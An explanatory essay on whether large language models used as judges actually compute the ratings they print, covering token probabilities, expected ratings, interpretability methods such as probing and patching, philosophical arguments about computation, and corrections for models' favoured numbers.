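# Whether Language Models Compute the Scores They Give

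## How a language model produces a score, and what is in dispute

People often ask a large language model, a program that continues text, to give a number for the quality of an essay, the merit of a plan, or the chance that its own last answer was right. Researchers call a model that scores or compares texts an LLM judge. People disagree about whether the number reflects an evaluation carried out inside the model or is only the kind of number that usually appears at that point in a text.

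Rating a news summary is a typical case. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced a prompt for this task, and later studies have kept its form. The prompt defines coherence on a scale from 1 to 5 (a coherent summary builds from sentence to sentence and is not a heap of related facts), gives the article and the summary, and ends with "Coherence:" followed by a blank. The model fills the blank with "4".

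### From the prompt to the number

The prompt is first cut into tokens, the units of text that the model processes. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a digit. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through the model's layers. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Google's Gemma 3 as a judge. In that version, each list has 5,376 numbers and passes through 62 layers.

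Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron transforms the information already at a position. Each part adds its output to the position's vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it. The internal numbers the model computes for a particular prompt are called its activations.

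Attention lets each position draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. In the summary task, the article comes first, so the summary's tokens can take up information from the article but not the reverse. The last position, just after "Coherence:", can draw on everything before it. If the model has formed any assessment of the summary by the time it must produce a digit, that assessment must be somewhere in the activations at these positions.

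After the last layer, a step called unembedding turns the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit for "4" is 0.81 higher than the logit for "3", then "4" is about 2.25 times as probable. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one, drawn in proportion to the probabilities. The token it picks, here "4", is the rating token. For a longer answer, the software appends the new token to the prompt and runs the whole model again, so a judge that writes out its reasons before the score can also use those reasons when it produces the score.

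### The printed score and the expected rating

Suppose that the probabilities for the scores 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.20. The most probable token is "4". But one can also average the possible scores, weighting each by its probability, and this gives the expected rating:

(1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.10) + (3 × 0.20) + (4 × 0.45) + (5 × 0.20) = 3.65

Now take a second summary, with probabilities of 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.35. The printed answer is again 4, but the expected rating is 4.10. Liu and colleagues adopted the average because printed scores hide differences of this sort. Their models mostly returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, and on some tasks a single digit, such as 3, dominated. (The second habit may come from a number prior, a tendency to produce some numbers more often than others whatever the model is rating.)

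The average carries information that the most probable score does not. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two on pairs of responses with a known better response, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. With a small Llama model that scored each response separately from 1 to 9, using the average raised accuracy on one benchmark from 72.2% to 79.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from ties. The two responses had the same most probable score in 35% of the pairs, and in those pairs the average still agreed with the known preference 69% of the time. When the model had to write a short explanation before scoring, the gain fell to about three points, because the probabilities were by then concentrated around one digit.

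The researcher calculates the 3.65 from the model's output, and the model need not represent that number anywhere. If the probabilities of the scores 1 to 5 were 0.30, 0.05, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.35, the model would print "5", but the expected rating would be 3.30, which is close to a score with a probability of only 0.05. Haldar and colleagues use only the logits of the five digits to calculate the average rating and then round it, so they would record a 3. A model that assigned the same five probabilities to every summary would also have an expected rating with two decimals, even though it had not evaluated any of the summaries.

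### What a heuristic is

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the idea that a real evaluation would have to be exact, or at least good. Computer chess shows why it need not be. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, wanted a machine to choose sensible moves, and no practical method exists for working out whether an arbitrary position is won, drawn or lost. Shannon therefore proposed a formula that adds up features of the board. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1; each doubled, backward or isolated pawn costs half a point; each available legal move adds a tenth. The score is White's total minus Black's. (The king counts 200, so that its loss outweighs everything else.)

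If White has an extra rook, Black has an extra knight and an extra pawn, White has one more doubled pawn than Black, and White has six more legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so White is slightly better.

Shannon called this function crude and some of its weights a rough estimate. It is badly wrong in the middle of an exchange, when one side is a queen ahead for a single move. It is still plainly a computation, because the score depends on features of the position that matter for winning, and the formula can score positions nobody has seen. Shannon contrasted it with a "dictionary" that would list the right move for every possible position, which he dismissed because it would need about 10<sup>43</sup> entries.

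Heuristic scoring means assigning a number or rank by an approximate rule that weighs relevant features. A language model could do this with features of prose, as Shannon's chess formula does with rooks and pawns, using weights learned in training rather than estimated by a programmer. LLM judges have many errors and biases, but that alone doesn't show that they aren't scoring, since Shannon's formula has errors and biases too.

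### Two hypotheses and a mixed case

One hypothesis is that language models do heuristic scoring. The layers use features of the text to build up a representation in the activations of how good the summary is, and this representation sets the probabilities of the digits. On this view, models learn to score as a by-product of learning to predict the next word. This is possible because ratings in ordinary text often follow the thing rated, and a model that could tell a favorable review from an unfavorable one would predict the number of stars better.

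The rival hypothesis is that the model produces a number that fits its place in the text but does not depend on the quality of the thing rated. This hypothesis also has support. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that training starts from random parameters and adjusts them, over trillions of attempts, to make the correct next word slightly more likely. Predicting a digit between 1 and 5 after "Coherence:" already achieves most of this. As a starting point, Elhage and colleagues analyse the extreme case, a model with no layers. It can only predict the next token from the present one, such as "Obama" from "Barack". Given a colon at the end of a form, it would assign the same probabilities to the digits whether the summary was excellent or gibberish. Larger models keep this direct route from the present token to the output, alongside what their layers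 add.

A modern model's ratings plainly vary with the text, so few people would defend the extreme case for it. The harder cases are ratings that vary with the wrong things. A judge that gives long summaries a 4 and short ones a 2 responds to its input, and its scores could agree fairly well with human ones, since long summaries may often be better. But if its scores depend only on length, two summaries of equal length get the same score however much they differ in quality, and the number is still score-like text. *Beyond Scores* (2026), a study of two judges that their developers had trained specially for evaluation, draws a similar line between structured processing and an ad hoc mapping from surface features to rating tokens, and concludes that these two judges show structure. How much structure counts as "computing" is partly a philosophical question.

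A third possibility is that a model carries out a real evaluation but distorts it when converting it to a number. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A version of Gemma 3 was asked how similar in meaning two descriptions of the same scene were, a boy jumping into a lake. It answered 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, but "No" when only the answer format was changed to yes or no. The paper argues that a shared part of the network computes the judgment and that separate, fragile branches translate it into digits or words.

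This mixed case matters because agreement with human raters, the usual way to assess a judge, cannot detect it. Haldar and colleagues point out that low agreement could mean either that the judge never formed an assessment or that it formed one but gave a score that didn't reflect it. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) calls the difference between what a judge represents and what its verdict shows the internal–output gap. A better way of reading out the score would help where this gap exists, but it cannot recover an assessment that the judge never formed.

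### What depends on the answer

Developers use LLM judges to evaluate outputs, rank models and produce the preference data on which they train new ones. The last use is the most vulnerable to scoring errors, because training pushes a model towards whatever earns a high score. If scores rise with length or a familiar style, the new model will learn to write at length or in that style. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that their GPT-4 judge gave higher scores to summaries written by GPT-3.5 than to human ones, even where human raters preferred the human summary. They warned that using such a judge's scores as rewards could lead models to reinforce their own habits.

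Safety research also relies on these scores. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in fine-tuned models, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade each response from 0 to 100, separately for alignment with human values and for coherence. The final grade is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so a 60% probability of "30" and a 40% probability of "40" give 34. Whether 34 is more informative than "somewhere in the lower middle" depends on what produced those probabilities.

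Programs also use scores to guide a search. In Shannon's scheme, the machine assumes that the opponent will answer each move with the reply that has the lowest score for the machine, and it plays the move for which that lowest score is highest. If the lowest scores for three moves are +1, −7 and −6, it plays the first. A program that has a language model rate possible plans or next steps also relies on the ratings to choose among them. If the model gave ratings without evaluating the options, they would direct the search at random or always towards the same sort of option.

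A model can also state, in words or numbers, how likely its answer is to be correct, which is called its verbal confidence. A researcher can instead calculate an estimate from the model's token probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this second method for a model that judges whether a piece of reasoning is correct. It divides the probability of the "yes" tokens by the combined probability of the "yes" and "no" tokens. The judge will usually print "yes" whether the result is 0.51 or 0.99. A user deciding whether to check the answer would want to know which it was, and whether either figure is related to the reasoning.

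### Tools for looking inside

Researchers examine activations with several methods, which support claims of different strength. A score is decodable if an observer can read it from the activations, influential if editing it there changes the output, and used if the model relied on it to produce a particular answer. The dispute is about whether models use the scores in this last sense.

A probe is a small separate model that learns to predict some property from activations. To build one for coherence, a researcher records the activations for many summaries that experts have rated, fits the probe on most of them and tests it on the rest. Haldar and colleagues used 1,280 summaries for fitting and 320 for testing. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) gives the formula for the simplest kind of probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts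 the sum into a probability. Researchers use simple probes because a powerful one might learn to judge summaries by itself. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that even an accurate simple probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe has found.

The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the unembedding step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though the model had to answer at that point. In the summary example, it could show "3" as the top token halfway through and "4" as the top token later. Lincroft and colleagues caution that the method is an approximation, because later layers may overwrite a top token, and information the model relies on may never appear as one.

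Patching is an intervention that edits a model's activations during a run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a coherent summary and the same summary with its sentences shuffled. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second while overwriting some activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the rating changes. If activations from the coherent summary restore a high rating, they were sufficient for it in that setting. Copying activations from the shuffled summary into the run on the coherent one tests whether the activations they replace were necessary. The two tests can disagree. If a high rating requires two components to work together, restoring only one does not raise the rating, but damaging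 either one lowers it.

Steering adds a vector to the model's activations instead of swapping them. A researcher can get this vector by averaging the activations for two contrasting sets of inputs, such as good and bad summaries, and subtracting one average from the other. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes adding the resulting direction, or steering vector, to the residual stream while the model runs. Adding a larger multiple of the vector makes the steering stronger. Feldhus and colleagues found their direction through a more elaborate search, and moderate steering along it in one attention component of Gemma 3 changed a similarity rating from 3 to 4.

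Ablation removes a component's contribution to test what depends on it. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Removing a large enough part of any model will ruin its ratings along with everything else it does, so Feldhus and colleagues compare each ablation with the removal of an equally large random set of components. A rating that survives ablation doesn't prove that the removed component played no part in it, because researchers have seen other components change their behaviour and take over the work of the one they had switched off, which Quanta Magazine describes as self-repair.

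## When a next-token predictor counts as computing a score

Probing and patching can help settle the dispute only if researchers agree on which findings would show that a model computes a score. Some critics think no such finding could matter, because a system that has only learned to predict text is not the kind of system that can evaluate anything.

### The sceptical argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is the relation between those forms and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is the communicative intent behind it, or what the speaker wants to achieve by using it. Understanding an expression means getting from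 *e* to *i*. Training text contains only the expressions, so on this view more text would not help.

Their best-known illustration is an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that after similar messages, and A may well accept the answer. But when a bear chases A and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

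The octopus's reply about the catapult is an evaluation and a clear case of score-like text. The octopus would have sent the same words about a catapult that could not work.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) explains why people accept such replies. Readers form a picture of a writer's beliefs and intentions, even when the text has no writer. Someone who reads "Coherence: 4" will take it as a judgment, because a person who wrote it would have made one. The paper uses "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings together linguistic forms from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning.

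The version most relevant to scores is in Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Shanahan holds that when we prompt a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was", we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public text, even though the completion "Neil Armstrong" looks like an answer to a question about history. He argues that a bare model, without the chatbot software around it, "is not in the business of making judgements", and that its internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth. By the same reasoning, someone who ends a prompt with "Coherence:" is only asking which digit would probably appear there.

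The sceptics also had experimental evidence. Bender and Koller's paper cites two studies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In one, BERT did surprisingly well at a task that involves following arguments, but its accuracy fell to chance when researchers added copies of the test items with one part negated, so that particular words no longer gave the answer away. In the other, BERT had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It relied on how many words the two sentences shared, and it did much worse than chance on examples designed to defeat this shortcut. A model that judges summaries by their length would fail in the same way on good short ones.

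### What a training objective leaves open

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the objective rewards a model only for giving a high probability to the token that came next. It does not specify how the model should arrive at that probability. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that we can learn little from a model's task about how the model performs it.

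The most likely continuation of the prompt "4,817 plus 2,956 equals" is 7,773, because people who write out sums mostly get them right. A model could produce 7,773 because it is the most likely continuation, and find out that it is the most likely by adding the two numbers. Similarly, a model could work out which digit is likely to follow a summary by assessing the summary.

OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text, added two-digit numbers with almost no errors. In the same year, Bender and Koller concluded that even small sums were probably beyond any model that learns only from text. They had given GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number.

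Their argument also has an exception that matters for scores. They claim that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub could not run a Java program, since the code alone doesn't show what it does. But they accept that some of this code includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner able to interpret these tests would have partial access to meaning. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an experiment that used this kind of data. Charles Jin, a doctoral student at MIT, trained a language model on small robot-control programs together with their inputs and outputs. About three-quarters of the way through training, it wrote correct programs for more than 90% of prompts. A product review followed by a number of stars is arguably a similar pair, because the website defines the number as a degree of approval.

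Shanahan's objection rests on a bare model's inability to check its words against the world, so it is weaker for some ratings than for others. Shanahan accepts that logic doesn't require such checks. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, we can infer that Gilfred is splonky without ever observing a squirgle. Rating a summary's coherence is similar because the article and the summary are both in the prompt. Rating a business plan, or the chance that an answer about Rwanda is correct, depends on facts outside the prompt, and for those the model has only what it absorbed in training.

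According to the same paper, one could fully trust a model's arguments only after reverse engineering the model and finding a mechanism that follows the logical structure of the problem. Whether a model reasons is therefore an empirical question. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) adds that the earlier paper was about when words such as "belief" are appropriate and was never meant to show that a model is "just" a next-token predictor. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), another of Shanahan's papers, calls current models "surely more than 'stochastic parrots'".

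Beckmann and Queloz describe a case in which a model that learned to predict moves also learned to represent the board. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a transformer, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without ever showing it the board. They then fitted 64 probes, one for each square, to read from the activations whether the square was empty, held a piece belonging to the player about to move, or held an opponent's piece. The probes were almost always right. When the researchers edited the activations to change what they encoded about a square, the model's moves changed to match the altered board.

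Othello is a small, closed world, and later analysis suggests that the model tracks the board with many local rules, some of which apply only to a single square. The model still shows that a system trained only to predict the next token can learn to do so by tracking something that never appears in its training text.

### Does good prediction require computation?

Defenders of language models sometimes make the stronger claim that a model could not predict text so well unless it computed whatever the text depends on. For scores, we can work out when this is true.

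During pretraining, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A model that ignores the text and always gives each score its overall frequency pays an average penalty equal to the entropy of the scores, H(S). A model that makes perfect use of the text X pays H(S | X), the uncertainty that remains for someone who has read it. The most a model can gain by reading is therefore

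H(S) − H(S | X)

If 5% of the reviews on a website give one star, 5% two, 10% three, 20% four and 60% five, the entropy of the scores is 1.67 bits. On another site, where 96% of reviews give five stars and each other score gets 1%, it is 0.32 bits. Even if the text of a review fully determined its score, reading the text would reduce the prediction loss about five times as much on the first site as on the second. If reviewers give different scores after writing much the same review, H(S | X) is higher and the reduction is smaller. When a default prediction does almost as well as one based on the text, training gives a model little reward for improving on the default.

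The penalty also doesn't depend on how a model improves its predictions. If a few words such as "terrible" and "loved" were enough to save 1.4 of the 1.67 bits, a careful reading could save at most another 0.27. A review also states an opinion of the product, so the model only has to convert that opinion into stars. An LLM judge scoring a news summary has no such opinion to convert. Examples in which a score follows the work it rates, such as marked essays, are probably much rarer in training text than reviews with star ratings.

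A model also cannot avoid computing scores by memorizing one for every possible summary, because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible texts of 100 tokens. Even if only one in 10<sup>400</sup> of them were a sensible summary, there would be 10<sup>70</sup> summaries, more than any model could store scores for. A model whose ratings match the quality of new summaries must therefore be using some general rule.

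In a smaller domain, a model can at first predict its training data perfectly by memorizing it, without a general method. Beckmann and Queloz recount an experiment in which a small transformer learned addition with numbers that wrap around after 112, as hours do after 12. The full table has only 12,769 entries, and the researchers trained the model on some of them. It soon got all of these right and most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%, because it had developed a general method. This happened consistently only when the researchers also penalized large weights, which discouraged memorizing.

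Some cases fall in between. Communications of the ACM's article reports that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a language model on taxi journeys in New York, and that it learned to give usable routes through Manhattan. When they reconstructed the street map implied by its internal states, they found flyovers and connections that do not exist. The model gave impossible routes when the prompt included closures and diversions. Its map was good enough to predict ordinary journeys, the only kind it had trained on. An LLM judge could likewise have a rule that works on the usual kinds of summary but fails on a deliberately strange one.

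### Training after pretraining

The term "next-token predictor" also fits current models less well than it fitted GPT-2. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces whole answers and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Shanahan considered an early form of this, with rewards based on human preferences, and thought it changed little. A raw model might complete "Boris Frump is a" (Frump is an invented politician) with lavish praise or an insult. After training with raters who prefer neutral answers, it might say "a well-known politician". Shanahan describes the result as still a model of human text, slightly skewed towards what raters like.

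The description "next-token predictor" is harder to defend now that developers also train models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, and the text leading to it need not resemble anything a person has written. The model still produces one token at a time, so "next-token" accurately describes its output format but leaves out much of the training.

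This removes a premise from the sceptical argument but does not show that models evaluate what they rate. If developers reward a judge for agreeing with experts, they favour real evaluation, but also any shortcut that matches the experts' judgements just as often.

### What a transformer could compute

One might also doubt that the architecture can compute a score. Mathematical results on this address which functions a transformer could compute with suitable weights.

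In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the best-known limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. If its internal numbers have limited precision, it can compute only what a constant-depth threshold circuit can. Such a circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, and it has the same number of layers however long the input is. These circuits can count, add, multiply and compare totals, so the limit does not rule out a weighted sum like Shannon's chess formula. They probably cannot follow a process in which each step depends on the last and the number of steps grows with the input. A model might therefore be able to compute a score in one pass by weighing features, but it might not be able to if the score depends on playing out a long plan.

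Intermediate tokens relax the limit, because a model that writes out its reasoning can work on its own earlier results. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the gain depends on how many steps the model writes. The gain is small if the number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. If the number is proportional to the length, a transformer can check any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check. If the number is polynomial in the length, a transformer can solve all the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, and no others.

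Eran Malach's 2023 paper *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors Are Universal Learners* shows that intermediate tokens help even very simple predictors. A predictor that can only compare a weighted sum of its inputs with a cutoff cannot compute whether exactly one of two bits, *a* and *b*, is 1, because no choice of weights and cutoff separates the cases correctly. But it can first output a token *c* that is 1 only when both bits are 1, since this just requires checking whether *a* + *b* is at least 2. Then *a* + *b* − 2*c* is 1 when exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Malach proved more generally that a linear next-token predictor trained on text containing suitable intermediate steps can approximate any function that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute efficiently.

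Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* shows that transformers can do everything constant-depth threshold circuits can do if the prompt contains enough blank filler tokens. Their *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, from the same year, shows that transformers can also solve more problems if the number of layers grows slowly with the length of the input.

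These theorems show that no general barrier prevents a next-token predictor from computing a score, but they don't establish whether a particular model does so. Actual models can do much less than their size would allow. Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University, whose work Communications of the ACM also describes, tested prompts such as a request for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The models readily identified Stevie Wonder, but they often failed to identify his mother if they had identified him too late in their layers. Models tended to spend the first half of their layers identifying the singer, however many layers they had, so larger models did not avoid the problem by finishing that step sooner.

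### When a physical system computes something

An older worry is that anything can count as computing. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a limited list of states and a rule for moving between them. For example, a program might go through the states A, B, A, B. A rock changes slightly from second to second, as its temperature and atoms do. If we call its condition in the first and third seconds "A" and its condition in the second and fourth "B", the rock has run the program. In the same way, we could label the activations from a single run of a language model as the steps of any scoring formula whose result is 4.

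Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that this argument fails because Putnam's labels cover only what the rock happened to do. If a program has a rule that leads from state C to state D, a system that implements the program must have a state C that would lead to D, even if the system never enters C. In a complex computation, each state has several components. Chalmers also requires each component to correspond to its own part of the physical system, with the same causal relations between the parts as between the components. A machine that implements Shannon's formula would need separate parts for material, pawn structure and mobility, and a change to one of them would have to change the total by the right amount.

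Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of a program as it runs. This may matter for theories of the mind, but it is not a problem for scoring, because a user of an LLM judge wants to know what score it would have given to a worse summary, and the trace of one run cannot show that. The philosopher Shagrir raises a different difficulty. On the available theories, including Chalmers's, one system could implement several complex automata at once, so finding one computation in a model does not rule out others.

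A lookup table is harder to exclude than a rock. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. After each remark, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but only by searching. A table that gave an expert's score for every possible summary would work in a similar way. It would even have the right dispositions, since it would have given a worse summary a lower score. Brown, in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, objects that the automata in Chalmers's theory are too powerful because they can perform any computation in a single step. We have to look at what happens between the input and the output to tell a calculation from a table.

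Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a precise way to do this. Let L be the network and H a simpler description of the computation it might be carrying out. One needs a translation τ from states of L to states of H, and a translation ω from edits of L to edits of H. L implements H if, for every edit *i* that the translation covers,

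τ(Run(L<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(H<sub>ω(*i*)</sub>)

Editing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding edit to the simple description and running it.

One of their examples shows why edits matter. The task is to look at two shapes and two faces, and to answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. In one circuit, one component compares the shapes, another compares the faces, and a third checks whether the results agree. In another circuit, one component also compares the shapes, but a second works out the answer directly from all four pictures, and the output copies the second component's answer. The two circuits always give the same answer, and in both, an observer could read from one component whether the shapes match. However, forcing that component to the opposite value changes only the first circuit's answer.

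This account also becomes trivial if the translations can be arbitrarily complicated, because almost any large enough network that gives the right answers then implements any algorithm for the task. Geiger and colleagues accept this, but require a good explanation to also predict what the system will do with inputs nobody has tried. For example, if a child who can compare shapes and faces has learned the general method, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces.

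### Signs of a mechanism inside a language model

Beckmann and Queloz apply similar tests to real models. Their first example is a feature, a direction in the activations, that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active for varied descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. That showed sensitivity, but a feature for bridges in general would also have responded, so the researchers checked its specificity and found that it reached its highest values only for this bridge. When they amplified the feature, the model brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to unrelated questions, which showed that the feature had causal effects.

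A feature for summary quality would have to pass the same three tests. It must be high for good summaries on any subject and in any style, it must be lower for texts that are merely long, fluent or cheerful, and amplifying it must raise the rating.

Beckmann and Queloz treat such findings as signs of a kind of understanding, though one very different from that of humans. For example, language models often reach an answer through several pathways at once. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes all sports more likely, while another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely. Researchers call this a bag of heuristics. Beckmann and Queloz argue that people need simple principles because human working memory is small, and that a model can do without them.

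A model that uses a bag of heuristics can still compute a score, since Shannon's chess formula is also a collection of crude rules. But Shannon's machine adds the results of its rules into one total before it compares moves. In a language model, one pathway might raise the logit of "4" because the summary is fluent while another lowers it because a sentence is out of place. If these influences combine only in the logits of the digits, nothing earlier in the model corresponds to the summary's overall quality. This is a borderline case, and it looks more like scoring if the combined assessment also governs other answers, such as a choice between two summaries or a verdict in words.

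### A standard for scores

These arguments suggest that a language model computes a score if the score depends on relevant features of the thing rated, this dependence passes through a graded quantity inside the model, that quantity causes the output, and the same process extends to new cases.

The requirement that a score depend on relevant features excludes a judge that always answers 4 and a judge that scores by length. Which features are relevant depends on the question. If the question is about coherence, shuffling a summary's sentences should lower its rating, but replacing a name with another of the same length throughout the article and the summary should not.

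A lookup table doesn't meet the requirement for a graded quantity, because it has entries but nothing that rises and falls with quality. The quantity need not be a single neuron or a number from 1 to 5, but it must put summaries in some order, with intermediate values for middling ones. A model that only separated gibberish from normal prose would be classifying, which is a simpler task.

The causal requirement excludes a model that contains an accurate assessment but gives a default answer without using it, just as the second circuit contains a comparison of shapes that it doesn't use. The requirement that the computation extend to new cases excludes a rule that works only on familiar material, like the taxi model's map. A model can meet this last requirement partially. For example, it might compute scores for news summaries but give legal summaries a default score.

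The three levels of evidence introduced earlier (decodable, influential and used) follow a distinction in Mukherjee and Sitaram's *Opening LLM Judges*. They claim to have shown that human preferences are decodable from judges' activations and that editing the activations influences the verdict, but they say explicitly that they have not shown use. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), which predicts from activations whether a judge will change its verdict when two answers swap places, likewise claims only a predictive signal, not causal use.

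Each level can hold without the next. In the second circuit, the comparison of shapes is decodable, but editing it doesn't influence the answer. A value can also influence ratings without the model ordinarily using it. For example, adding a strong enthusiasm vector to a model's activations may well raise its ratings, even if enthusiasm plays no part in the ratings it gives without intervention. The causal part of the standard requires evidence of use, which means showing that the values that arise in ordinary runs account for the ratings in those runs through the model's own computation.

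The standard does not require consciousness or understanding. Shannon's formula meets it, and nobody thinks the formula has experiences or knows what chess is. One can accept Bender and Koller's argument that a model never recovers a writer's communicative intent and still ask whether it weighs the order of the sentences before it prints a digit. Meeting the standard also does not show that a model has beliefs in Shanahan's sense, which involves finding things out by interacting with a shared world.

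Whether a judge computes a score is also separate from whether the score is accurate. A complete table of expert scores would be accurate without computing anything, and a judge that weighs relevant features badly still computes a score, though a poor one. According to Geiger and colleagues, an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about that property, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. Suppose a judge treats a sarcastic essay as sincere, its internal measure of quality drops as a result, and it prints a 2 for an essay that deserved a 5. Because the error reached the score through the internal measure of quality, it is evidence that the judge computed the score.

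## What the scores themselves reveal

Some of the evidence requires no access to a model's activations. A researcher can collect the scores a judge gives, change the prompt in ways that should not matter, and see whether the scores change.

The two hypotheses predict different results. If a judge does heuristic scoring, its scores should rise with quality, even among texts of the same length and style. They should also carry over to other scales, so a summary that gets 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 should get about 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the judge only produces score-like text, it should give certain numbers often, to good and bad texts alike, and changing the numbers on the scale should shift its ratings for reasons unrelated to the texts. In the mixed case, where the judge really evaluates the text but converts the evaluation badly to a number, the numbers should shift but the texts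 should mostly stay in the same order.

### Favourite numbers

A judge that gives most summaries a 4 may have a number prior, or most of the summaries may deserve a 4. To separate these possibilities, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, asked five models for numbers when there was nothing to rate. They had ChatGPT write 100 versions of a request for a random integer within the range of the rating scale. They kept the ten with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, and averaged the probability each model gave to each number across these ten. A model without a number prior would give every number the same probability. Llama 3.1 and Prometheus, a model trained for evaluation, favoured the highest numbers. Gemma 2 favoured both ends of the range, and Qwen 2.5 and Mistral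 favoured 1.

The correction compares these probabilities with equal ones. If U(*y*) is the probability of the number *y* when all numbers are equally likely, the correction term is

B(*y*) = log U(*y*) − log P<sub>random</sub>(*y*)

It is negative for numbers the model overuses and positive for those it neglects. When the model later rates a text, the researchers replace the logit *l*(*y*) of each score with

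*l*(*y*) + λB(*y*)

and apply softmax as usual. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction. They chose it, between 0.1 and 1, by trying out values on a separate set of examples with human ratings.

With λ = 1, this amounts to dividing each score's probability by its random-number frequency and rescaling the results to add to 1. Suppose a judge gives the scores 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and produces the same numbers "at random" with frequencies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Dividing gives 2, 1.5 and 0.71, and rescaling gives about 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17. The most probable score changes from 3 to 1, and the expected rating falls from 2.3 to about 1.7.

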